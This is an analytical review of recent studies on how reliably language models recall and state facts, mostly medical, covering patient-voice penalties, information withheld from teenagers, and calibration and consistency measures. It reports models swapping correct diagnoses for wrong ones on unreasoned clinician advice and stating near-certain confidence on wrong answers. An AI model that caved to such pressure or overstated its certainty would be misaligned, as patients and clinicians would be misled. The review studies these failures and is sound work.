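When a patient describes her symptoms, the model has to connect them with what it has learned. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) tested whether the way patients talk affects this step. They took 1,000 multiple-choice medical exam questions from the MedQA dataset and had a Gemini model retell each case in the voice of a clinician, of a patient worried about money and work, and of a patient who talks about family and tradition and describes symptoms in metaphors. An automatic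 check confirmed that each version kept all the original facts.

Twelve open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters correctly answered 63.5% of the questions phrased in the clinician's voice, 54.6% of those in the first patient voice and 53.1% of those in the second. Every model did worse with both patient voices than with the clinician's. Larger models were more accurate overall, but there was no sign that their accuracy dropped less with the patient voices.

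In one case, a 53-year-old shopkeeper has become irritable and forgetful, struggles to find words, and has accused a customer of witchcraft. He has no hallucinations. The correct answer is Pick's disease, a form of frontotemporal dementia. The most tempting wrong answer is Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations. Eleven models gave the following numbers of correct answers, first directly and then after rewriting the account as a clinical summary:

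| Version of the case | Answered directly | Answered after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 8 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Patient worried about money and work | 2 of 11 | 5 of 11 |
| Patient who speaks of family and tradition | 2 of 11 | 8 of 11 |

In the last version, the shopkeeper says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Singh and colleagues think the models mistook this metaphor for a symptom. But the models did just as badly with the other version in the patient's voice, where he says plainly that he isn't seeing things. That version also ends with the complete original question, which explicitly rules out hallucinations.

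The clinician's version may also have made the case easier to diagnose. The original question says the man is very rude to his customers. The clinician changed this to "social disinhibition", a textbook sign of frontotemporal dementia. Technical terms like this could help a model recall the diagnosis. If so, some of what Singh and colleagues regard as misreading would be closer to failed recall, and rewriting would help by supplying the missing cues. Their experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

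Rewriting roughly halved the penalty for the patient voices, from 9.8 points to 4.7, in the 11 models that could do it. Accuracy on the patients' accounts rose by 3.9 points. Telling the models to ignore how the patient talks reduced the penalty by only 14%, or by 22% when they also reasoned step by step. Having them fill in a form with the clinical facts reduced the penalty as much as rewriting did, but the form lost more information and answers were 7.1 points less accurate.

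The rewritten accounts are not safe to use unchecked. About a third of those based on a patient voice gave an age that the patient had not stated, and this age was typically off by eight years. Between a fifth and a third contained an invented vital sign, test result or dose.

The three voices differ in more than tone. The patients' accounts are in the first person and more than twice as long as the clinician's. About half leave out the exact age, and most add some medically relevant detail, such as a home remedy. Singh and colleagues found no effect of length or added detail, and only a small effect of the missing age. On the 106 questions where both patients gave their age and added at most one relevant detail, the penalty was 6.5 points. They did not test the effect of the first person, or of the setting used to make the Gemini model's text more random when it wrote the patients' accounts.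 It is also unclear how well the results apply to real patients, because the accounts include unlikely phrasing, such as a complaint that words hide "like shy birds in a thicket".

### Withheld: who seems to be asking

Models also change what they mention depending on who seems to be asking. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) asked six commercial models four questions about quitting smoking. Each question followed an introduction from one of twelve imaginary users, including a 16-year-old high school student and a 40-year-old lung specialist who smokes in secret. The models gave 2,880 answers, half of them without further instructions. In that half, they mentioned prescription drugs for quitting 32–67 percentage points less often to teenagers than to the adult age group that was told about them most often. The rates in the table are rounded.

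| Model | Teenagers | Adult group with the highest rate | Teenagers, with the "factual floor" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 88% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 90% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 75% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 88% | 83% |
| Grok 4.3 | 55% | 100% | 75% |

The models clearly had the facts, since they usually gave them to adults, but it is less clear whether they were wrong to leave them out for adolescents. The FDA has not approved these drugs for adolescents, and the US panel that issues guidelines on preventive care considers the evidence on treating adolescents insufficient. These are reasons not to recommend the drugs to a 16-year-old, but they hardly justify failing to mention them. The automatic scoring only checked whether a drug's name appeared, so it counted an answer that advised against the drug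 the same as one that recommended it.

Five of the six models gave self-described experts fewer basic facts than novices. Out of seven kinds of fact, such as withdrawal symptoms and nicotine replacement, Claude Sonnet gave novices an average of 4.2 and experts 2.7. In one answer to a self-described lung specialist, it discussed shame and included only two of the seven. The experts also differed from the novices in occupation and smoking history, so expertise may not be the cause. Still, people who tell a model about themselves to get a better answer may get a less complete one.

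The last column of the table shows the effect of an instruction to give every user the same core facts, which Yousefi and colleagues call a "factual floor". Models could still adapt their tone and vocabulary. The instruction narrowed the gap between age groups in every model, but its effect on the total number of facts varied. Excluding a question about pregnancy, during which the drugs are not recommended, Claude Sonnet's answers rose from 3.7 facts to 5.1, while Grok's fell from 6.1 to 5.5. Grok mentioned health risks less often, even though the instruction asked for them. Matching the rate for teenagers to the rate for adults may also be the wrong aim, and Yousefi and colleagues recommend a version of the instruction that takes age into account.

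Newer models behave in a similar way. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) presented 19 mental health cases to 41 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. They wrote each case as a clinician's notes, as a relative's description and as a casual message from the patient. One case was binge-eating disorder, for which the FDA has approved only one drug, lisdexamfetamine. The table shows how often the models recommended it.

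| Question | Clinician | Relative | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would you recommend? | 92% | 36% | 18% |
| Are there any medications you would recommend? | 91% | 83% | 79% |

When patients asked about medication, most answers included the drug. The models could therefore recall it from the patient's description, but they rarely mentioned it in reply to the open question. On that question, 25 of the 41 models recommended it to the clinician in all three attempts and to the patient in none. Failed recall may explain part of the gap between 91% and 79% in the second row, particularly since clinicians' notes name the diagnosis, but that gap is much smaller than the one in the first row.

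An answer that leaves out the drug is not necessarily bad, because therapy is a reasonable first suggestion and a model may sensibly leave medication to a doctor. A patient can still learn about the drug by asking about medication, but only if it occurs to her that there might be one.

### Abandoned: giving up a correct diagnosis

Users sometimes tell a model what someone else thinks. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 1,035 medical cases, one piece of information at a time, and asked for a diagnosis. They then told the model that either experienced clinicians or neighbours without medical training favoured another diagnosis, which was always wrong, and asked it to reconsider. The models received no new findings about the patient and could decline to answer. The table shows the share of all cases in which a model replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one.

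| Model | After advice from clinicians | After advice from neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.2% | 1.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 30.9% | 1.2% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 19.5% | 4.3% |
| Med42-70B | 33.1% | 2.3% |
| Med42-8B | 37.3% | 5.6% |

The last four models, which had special medical training, deferred to the clinicians most often. When MedGemma-27B replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one, it adopted the clinicians' suggestion 97% of the time. All seven models switched to a wrong diagnosis more often than they declined to answer.

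It is reasonable to give an experienced clinician's opinion more weight than a neighbour's, and a model that never changed its mind would ignore good advice. When Fang and colleagues gave models the opinions of panels of five clinicians who disagreed, the models gave the correct diagnosis more often when more of the clinicians supported it. But the models also abandoned answers they had correctly worked out from the full evidence when given an opinion without reasons.

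Few of these models were strong, and GPT-5-mini ran with minimal thinking. In a small trial of 50 cases, the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 68% of the time when clinicians suggested only the wrong diagnosis, and 96% of the time when four of five clinicians supported the right one. Fang and colleagues did not test a remedy, but their results suggest that, as a precaution, users can ask for the model's own view before they mention anyone else's.

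### Outside medicine: laboratory safety

Models make similar errors on questions about laboratory safety. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models with multiple-choice questions and realistic scenarios, such as students heating flammable solvents in open containers. GPT-4o scored highest on the text-only multiple-choice questions, at 86.6%. When the models had to list the hazards in a scenario themselves, none scored above 70%. None of the models is newer than early 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do, but the kinds of error are still useful to know.

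Hints barely improved the stronger models' multiple-choice scores and sometimes lowered them, so missing facts do not seem to have been the main problem for these models. The most common fault was poor judgement about which risks matter most. One question asked which pair of chemicals is more toxic together than the sum of their separate effects. GPT-4o's working included the fact that alcohol and chlorinated solvents may do more damage to the liver in combination, which pointed to the right answer, but it chose benzene and carbon tetrachloride, whose effects only add up.

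In the scenarios, models focused on a few dramatic dangers and omitted others, especially mistakes in handling equipment. When an answer omits a hazard, the model may have failed to recall it or may have left it out as too minor. Retrieval often made the answers worse, while further training on safety material helped the smaller models considerably.

### How much of premise 2 depends on recall

Another part of Fang and colleagues' experiment gives the best sign of failed recall in these medical studies. Before any advice, the seven models chose the right diagnosis from a list in 76.9% of cases, but named it without a list in only 57.0%. Guessing explains part of the difference. If the models had known 57% of the answers and guessed the rest from four options, they would have scored about 68%. The remaining nine points suggest that they sometimes recognised a diagnosis they could not produce.

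That would fit the WikiProfile results, where a list of options removed the disadvantage on reverse questions. A diagnosis is like a reverse question because it runs from the symptoms to the disease, while a textbook names the disease first. However, a diagnosis also takes reasoning, and a list of options makes that easier too.

None of these studies tested whether the models had encoded the facts they got wrong, so none of them measures failed recall in the strict sense. Researchers could easily test this by checking whether a model can complete a warning from a drug label, then asking about the same warning in both directions, with both the brand name and the generic name. For now, the evidence for failed recall on high-stakes questions is mainly an inference from WikiProfile. If GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro fail to recall 11–12% of the ordinary facts they have stored, even with thinking, they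 probably fail to recall some drug warnings too. Such warnings are often rarer than the facts in WikiProfile, and patients often ask about them in reverse.

Premise 2, though, is about cues and does not require failed recall. Cues such as the patient's way of talking, signs of who is asking and other people's opinions all changed the models' answers. Missing facts are the exception, because no cue can make a model recall a fact it never stored. The premise is therefore well supported if "fail" covers leaving out or giving up a fact as well as being unable to recall it. For frontier models, the best evidence concerns facts they leave out, and some of those omissions are defensible. How often these models fail to recall a high-stakes fact is still unknown.

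## Whether a failed recall can be detected

Premise 3 of the argument against relying on models is that users can hardly tell when a model fails to recall a fact. A wrong dose reads just like a right one, so users can rarely spot the error from a single answer. Researchers have therefore looked for other signs, such as the model's stated confidence or whether it gives the same answer twice. Most of their studies test whether a sign identifies wrong answers, whatever the cause. Knowing that an answer is wrong is usually enough for users, because they have to look the fact up elsewhere whether the model never stored it or failed to recall it.

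### Six signals and two ways to score them

| Signal | How to obtain it | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ask the model how sure it is, from 0 to 100 | Anyone |
| Word probabilities | Read off the probability that the model gave to the words of its answer | Developers, and users of services that reveal these numbers |
| Repeated samples | Ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree | Anyone, though it is tedious without software |
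| Paraphrases | Ask the question in different words and compare the answers | The same |
| Added context | Put an irrelevant sentence before the question and see whether the answers shift | The same |
| Internal classifier | Train a small program to tell right answers from wrong ones by the model's internal activity | People with access to the model's weights |

The last of these is the kind of probe that Gekhman and colleagues used to look for hidden knowledge.

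Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its actual rate of correct answers. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right, and average the gaps:

*calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|*.

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 95% confidence and gets 45 of them right, then gives 40 answers with 50% confidence and gets 20 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 20 percentage points in the first group and zero in the second, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.20, or 0.12.

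AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means the score separates the two perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. A model can do well on calibration error and poorly on AUROC. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence has no calibration error, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. AUROC is therefore more useful to someone deciding which answers to check.

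### Adding an irrelevant sentence

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, compared four of these signals. They borrow an idea from the courtroom, where a lawyer tests a witness by asking about the same thing in different settings. Their measure, cross-contextual consistency, works as follows:

1. The model answers the question 30 times.
2. GPT-4.1 writes short sentences on the same topic that give no hint of the answer. For a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, one such sentence is that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career.
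3. The model answers another 30 times with these sentences in front of the question.
4. A program measures the distance *D* between the two sets of answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The consistency score is 1 − *D*.

If a model names the same EP in nearly all 60 answers, the score is close to 1. If it mostly names one EP without the extra sentences and another with them, the score is low. A model that split its answers evenly between two EPs in both sets would also score 1, even though the split shows that it is unsure. But guesses about names and titles tend to vary more than that, so two sets of 30 guesses seldom match.

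The 16 models came from the GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families, and had between 1 billion and 405 billion weights. The table shows their average results on SimpleQA Verified, the set of difficult factual questions.

| Signal | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.490 | 0.778 |
| Agreement across paraphrases | 0.773 | 0.411 |
| Agreement between repeated samples | 0.792 | 0.393 |
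| Stability with added context | 0.823 | 0.166 |

Stated confidence was worthless here. The models often gave a figure near 100% for wrong answers as well as right ones.

Added context did best on average, but its lead over repeated samples is small and uneven. Its AUROC was higher in ten models, tied in one, and lower in five, including GPT-4.1 (0.742 against 0.762) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.827 against 0.838). Its advantage in calibration is larger and holds for 15 of the 16 models. Some of that advantage may come simply from lower scores, since the models got most of these questions wrong and lowering the scores for any reason would improve calibration.

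The paraphrase results warrant more caution. For each model on SimpleQA, they differ from the repeated-sample results by almost exactly the same amount on all four measures that Wu and colleagues report. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, all four are worse by 0.017. Separate measurements would be unlikely to match this closely, so the results are weak evidence that paraphrases perform worse than repeated samples.

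On other kinds of questions, the AUROC for added context ranged from 0.597 for high-school statistics to 0.917 for simple arithmetic problems. None of the six tests was medical.

### What a clinician could do with such a score

In a hypothetical example, a clinician's software scores 1,000 answers about medicines, 900 of which are right. The score has an AUROC of 0.823. The clinician accepts answers that score above some cut-off and looks up the rest. The table assumes that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

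| Cut-off | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right | Answers to look up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 90% | 0 |
| Catches 80% of errors | 612 | 20 | 96.8% | 368 |
| Catches 95% of errors | 332 | 5 | 98.5% | 663 |

The score clearly helps her decide which answers to check first. With the cut-off in the middle row, she removes four errors in five for about a third of the work of checking every answer. But only the strictest cut-off meets the 98% standard that applies when a wrong answer does 50 times as much harm as a right one does good, and it leaves her with two thirds of the answers to look up.

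She also can't learn the right answer from the score. She can't assume the score works as well on drug interactions as on pop records, and she can choose a sensible cut-off only after testing it on similar questions whose answers she already knows. For a single patient, a high score makes a wrong answer less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Stated confidence in newer models

The models in that comparison were not the strongest available, so stronger models might not give such useless confidence figures. Their figures are somewhat better, though the improvement varies a lot from one model to the next.

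Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, asked five commercial models each SimpleQA question 50 times. They used half of each model's answers to a question to find the most common one, and the other half to measure how often it came up. Using the same answers for both would overstate the agreement, because the most common answer in a sample may have come up unusually often by chance.

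| Model | Correct | Calibration error of stated confidence | Calibration error of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2% | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Mistral Large | 26.0% | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Grok 4.20 (without reasoning) | 22.9% | 0.61 | 0.35 |

Across this and two other tests, agreement was better calibrated than stated confidence in 12 of 15 comparisons. One exception was Claude Opus 4.6. On average, its most common answer made up 83.5% of its answers to a question, but that answer was right only 48.2% of the time. Its stated confidence was lower, and therefore closer to its accuracy. Missing confidence figures counted as 100%, which may make some of the models look more overconfident than they were. SimpleQA is also designed to be hard, so overconfidence is probably smaller on everyday questions.

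*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable picture. It tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Some questions were spatial puzzles or arithmetic. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, such as the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter*, or for something no model could have learned, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The benchmark uses the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a model that guesses at random among four options and states a probability of 0.25 scores 0.1875 on average.

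Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had Brier scores of 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the models did worse than honest guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst at 0.367, though it was among the newest. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so calling the models with the lowest scores "best calibrated" slightly overstates the result.

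*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which appears to cover the most recent models with results of this kind, tested models from six companies as agents. GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90% or more. In the standard condition, 123 answers fell in this range, with an average confidence of 98.5%, but 82.9% of them were right and 21 were wrong. Claude Fable 5's confidence figures varied more widely. Agents do not answer from their weights alone, so this test provides little evidence about recall in particular. But whether or not an error comes from recall, a user who sees "98% confident" cannot detect it from that figure.

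### Wrong answers that never change

Agreement works as a signal because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. A model that is guessing tends to scatter its guesses, whereas one that recalls the fact keeps returning to it. How much an unchanging answer should raise someone's trust depends on how often wrong answers are unchanging too:

The odds that a consistent answer is right equal the odds before consistency was checked, multiplied by the share of right answers that are consistent and divided by the share of wrong answers that are consistent.

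A model that is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1 of being right. If 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones are consistent, a consistent answer has odds of 12 to 1, or a 92% chance of being right. If 80% of the wrong answers are consistent, the odds rise only to 4.5 to 1, or 82%, so the user learns almost nothing from the repetition. Wang and colleagues make the same point about the extreme case, in which a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

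Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, asked five small models 200 questions from medical licensing exams, each in five styles: as written, in formal clinical language, in everyday language, with an instruction to play a physician, and with almost no framing. Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion weights, was the most consistent. It gave the same answer in all five styles on 127 questions, and 77 of those answers were wrong.

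The model's most common answer was right for 80 of the 200. Of those 80 right answers, 50 (63%) were perfectly consistent, as were 77 of the 120 wrong ones (64%), so consistency was no evidence of correctness for this model. Hariprasad describes how this could mislead a physician if the model answers pulmonary embolism however she phrases the case, and she takes the repetition as a sign of confidence when the patient has pneumonia.

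Gemma 2 is tiny by current standards, and a preference for certain positions in the list of options could make its choices look stable. Larger models get more answers right, but the problem persists. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, defined a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model repeats, with the same meaning, in all of 15 further samples. In nine Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so as the models grew, while other errors became much rarer. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of a larger model's errors, which makes agreement between samples less useful for detecting them.

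Tan and colleagues then measured how well four kinds of detector distinguished each type of error from correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROC across four models and two question sets.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Repeated samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
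| Internal classifier, trained on other questions | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

The collapse in the repeated-samples row was almost inevitable, because the researchers picked these errors for their consistency. The drop in the other three rows is more informative. Even the classifier, which does not depend on repetition, is worse at distinguishing these errors from right answers.

A second model can help detect a failed recall. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Adding a classifier that read another model's internal activity raised the bottom-right range to 0.79–0.88. Ordinary users can't do that, but they can ask a model from a different company and treat disagreement as a warning. Agreement would be less reassuring than the 9.6% suggests. Wu and colleagues found questions on which their 16 models were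 on average both stable and wrong, probably because the models' training texts contain the same misconceptions.

### Confident errors on stored facts

The studies described so far do not separate missing facts from failed recall. A model that learned a falsehood might well repeat it with confidence, which would not be a recall failure. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) excluded such cases by starting with trivia and search questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly. They then put the same questions after one of two introductions. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. The other, which contains a few spelling mistakes, describes two students, Alice and Bob, taking a test.

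Some of the right answers turned into wrong ones. The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first word or part of a word, how far that probability exceeded the runner-up's, and how much repeated answers varied in meaning. For each measure, they set the cut-off that best separated right answers from errors. Between 10% and 40% of the errors still counted as certain.

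Post-training made Mistral 7B more confident in its errors. In the base version, about a fifth of the errors after the child's introduction had a probability of 0.5 or more. In the version trained to follow instructions, which is the kind people use, about a fifth had a probability of 0.9 or more. Gemma 2 27B was at least as confident in its errors as Gemma 2 9B.

The child's introduction is better evidence than the one about Alice and Bob. In the latter, Alice is the smarter of the two, Bob answers the questions, and half marks are enough to pass, so a model that answers wrongly may be playing a mediocre student. The child's introduction includes no such reason for wrong answers. The confident errors overlapped between the two settings far more than chance would predict. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, 27% of the confident errors in either setting appeared in both, compared with 4% for random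 selections of errors. In their later paper *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues call such cases "certainty misalignment" and again find that they form a stable group.

All these models are small. The nearest evidence for a stronger one comes from *Hallucination-R1* (2026). Yu, Wu and colleagues trained a model to reword questions so that the meaning stays the same but other models get them wrong. Of 5,437 simple single-fact questions that GPT-5 had answered correctly, it got 9.9% wrong after one rewording and 26.0% wrong under at least one of five rewordings. Average scores on WikiProfile could not reveal these flips between right and wrong. An ordinary user would see fewer of them, because the rewordings were built to cause them. A few would also have happened if GPT-5 had answered the original questions again.

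If every question had the same 9.9% risk of failure each time, about 41% would have failed at least once in five attempts. The actual figure was 26%, so the failures cluster on certain facts. This helps detection, because a fact that fails under one wording is more likely than average to fail under another. Asking in several ways is therefore a reasonable way to find facts the model recalls unreliably, but it works only if the user notices that the answers disagree, and the user must then find out which is right.

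### Asking models what they do not know

One can also try to sort questions into those a model can answer and those it cannot, rather than score each answer. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods for doing this on open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Two methods set a cut-off, one on word probabilities and the other on the model's stated confidence. A third trained a classifier on the model's internal states. The other three asked the model whether its answer was right, asked whether it needed more information, or added "none of the above" to the answer options.

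A method that correctly identifies gaps in a model's knowledge should flag the same questions when the answer options are reordered. Zhao and colleagues shuffled the options in a broad academic test given to three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Of the questions that a method flagged as unknown in at least one order, it flagged between 16% and 76% in both, depending on the method and the model. The models caused part of this inconsistency, since shuffling often changed their answers too. OLMo 2 kept the same answer on at most about a quarter of the questions that a method flagged in neither order.

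The methods also contradicted each other, and in the worst case two of them gave the same verdict on just 7% of questions. Two coin flips would agree half the time, so one method must have flagged nearly every question and the other almost none. Badly chosen cut-offs explain some of this disagreement. The standard procedure for setting them sometimes produced values as extreme as 0.98 or 0.01, and replacing these with 0.5 made verdicts based on stated confidence much more stable. The 7% figure is therefore better evidence that cut-offs need care than that models contain no information about gaps in their knowledge.

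The prompt strongly affected whether these small models could indicate that they needed more information. Mistral 7B almost never output a request for more information when the prompt included one easy worked example in which the model needed none. Its score for identifying questions it could not answer fell from 0.24 to 0.02, where 1 is perfect.

Larger and newer models do better in clear-cut cases. On the unknowable questions in *ConfidenceBench*, such as the one about the kiosk, the better models stated a confidence of about 25%, which is appropriate for a guess among four options. If anything, this was too low, since they guessed right more often than that. But the wording of a question about a kiosk on a particular day makes it clear that the question is unanswerable. Because a question about a rare drug looks much like one about a common drug, a model has to assess how reliable its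 own recall is instead of relying on the wording.

The same difficulty affects the decision to think for longer. Thinking recovers many facts that a model fails to recall at once, so a model that could predict these failures could think longer only when it needed to. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. More thinking improved the score up to a point, though higher accuracy may account for some of the gain. Because ffrench-Constant and colleagues chose the effort level, their results do not show whether GPT-5 could have identified the questions that needed more thinking.

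### What a user can notice

Premise 3 holds for someone who asks once and reads the answer. It is weaker for someone who uses software to repeat the question or puts it to a second model, because these checks expose many errors. Errors that a model makes every time stay hidden, and failed recall can easily produce them because repeating or rewording a reverse question does not change its direction.

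A patient could reverse the question herself. If a model names a drug as the likely cause of her rash, she could ask for that drug's side effects in a new conversation. If the list doesn't include a rash, she has reason to doubt the first answer. The studies above did not test this check, and it won't detect the error if the model names a drug that does cause rashes but fails to recall the one that caused hers.

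## What accuracy tests show about reliability in use

One premise of the argument against relying on language models is that published accuracy does not show how often they fail in use. A patient who asks a model about a drug wants to know how likely the answer is to be right, but the nearest figure she can find is the model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of questions with known answers.

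### How a short-answer test works

OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024 because the best models had become too good at older question sets such as TriviaQA. According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), it contains 4,326 short questions, and leading models of the time, such as GPT-4o, got fewer than half of them right. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut the set to 1,000 questions and corrected many of the answers. The questions are obscure, such as how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride in the 2017–18 season (the answer is 25).

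The test works as follows:

1. The model receives a question, with no answer options and no access to search.
2. A second language model compares the reply with the answer key and grades it as correct, incorrect or not attempted. For numbers, the key gives a range. The number of UN Volunteers in 2019 was 8,282, and anything from 8,199 to 8,365 passes.
3. Software combines the grades into a score.

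Haas and colleagues use the score

*F1 = 2ab / (a + b)*,

where *a* is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly and *b* is the share of attempted questions that it answers correctly. Suppose a model gets 600 questions right and 200 wrong, and declines the other 200. Then *a* is 0.60, *b* is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67. If it guesses at those 200 instead and gets 40 right, *a* and *b* are both 0.64, and so is F1.

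Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test itself, reports only *a* on its *SimpleQA Verified* page. The guessing model improves from 60% to 64% on this measure, although it now gives 360 wrong answers instead of 200. Since August 2026, Epoch AI has also told models that the test is "a guessing game" with no penalty for errors. Without this instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%, which made their scores hard to compare. The instruction makes the comparison fairer, but someone asking about a dose wants the model to avoid guessing.

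The score also depends on how the researchers chose the questions. Late in their work, Haas and colleagues dropped 73 questions that all the leading models had answered correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 fell from 58.4% to 55.6%. Earlier, when several questions shared a source, they had kept one that three leading models all got wrong, if there was one. Because the questions were chosen for their difficulty, the score probably understates how often a model is right about everyday matters. The answer key also still contains a few errors. For one sample question, it gives the latitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, as about 33.77, which is the city's longitude.

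### Recent scores with and without search

Google DeepMind (2025) reported in December that Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% of the SimpleQA Verified questions correctly, compared with 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro is now a year old. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had the best score on AA-Omniscience, a different test of recall and hallucination. It scored 54 on a scale from −100 to +100. If a right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point and declining counts as zero, that score could mean 77% right and 23% wrong, or 60% right, 6% wrong and 34% declined. Two models with these different results would pose very different risks to a patient.

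Scores are higher with search. The startup Oumi, working for the *New York Times*, ran all 4,326 original SimpleQA questions through Google's search engine and checked the AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the search results. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, 85% were correct in October 2025, when Gemini 2 generated them, and 91% in February 2026, after Google switched to Gemini 3. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. Both objections are fair, and Oumi also used an AI model to check the answers.

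The 72% and 91% results come from different versions of the question set and different graders, and The Decoder thinks the search engine was probably running a weaker version of Gemini 3, so the difference does not cleanly measure what search adds. High scores with search also do not carry over to every subject. *CIVI* (2026) tested models that search for civic information. On 150 questions that people also answered, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 77.3% of the time and the people 92.7%.

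None of these figures is *p*, the probability a patient would need to decide whether to act on an answer about her own drug.

### What one score per question hides

A benchmark usually asks about each fact once. Suppose a researcher asks a model about each of 100 facts in four different wordings, and the model gets 90 facts right in each wording. The average score is 90% whichever facts it misses, but the number of facts it gets right every time depends on how much the missed facts overlap between wordings.

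| Overlap of the errors | Facts right in all four wordings | Facts right in at least one |
|---|---|---|
| The same 10 facts fail in every wording | 90 | 90 |
| The errors are independent | 65.6 | Almost 100 |
| No fact fails in more than one wording | 60 | 100 |

In the last row, each of the four wordings has ten errors, all on different facts, so 40 facts are affected. The middle row is 0.9 to the fourth power. No pattern of errors can give fewer than 60 or more than 90.

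A person who asks once, in a randomly chosen wording, has a 10% chance of getting a wrong answer in every row. The row matters more to a hospital that puts the model on its website. If the 100 facts are drug warnings and patients use all four wordings, the model will give some patients wrong answers on 10 of the warnings in the first row and on 40 in the last. A wrong answer to one wording also does not show that a model lacks a hazardous fact, because it may answer another wording correctly.

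Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, measured these patterns. For each question, they estimated *A*, the share of wordings with the same meaning that a model answers correctly. For *k* randomly chosen wordings,

*chance that all are right = average of Aᵏ over the questions*,

*chance that at least one is right = average of 1 − (1 − A)ᵏ over the questions*.

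If *A* averages 0.9, the first formula gives at least 65.6% for four wordings, because the average of *A*⁴ is never less than 0.9⁴. The 60% case therefore requires a fixed set of wordings where the model fails on different facts for different wordings, as it might with a direct and a reverse question.

Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini reword the questions and two other models check that the meaning was unchanged, then tested more than 20 models, mostly without thinking. The typical model was right under some wordings and wrong under others on 55% of the questions in TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and on 37% in MMLU, a broad academic test. The figure for SimpleQA was only 6%, because these models failed most of its questions under every wording. A frontier model that gets most SimpleQA questions right has more correct answers that rewording could change, so the 6% is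 not evidence that rewording would rarely affect such a model.

The official wording could also mislead about individual questions. On 15.3% of the TruthfulQA questions and 11.3% of the MMLU questions, the typical model's result with the official wording was the opposite of its result with most other wordings.

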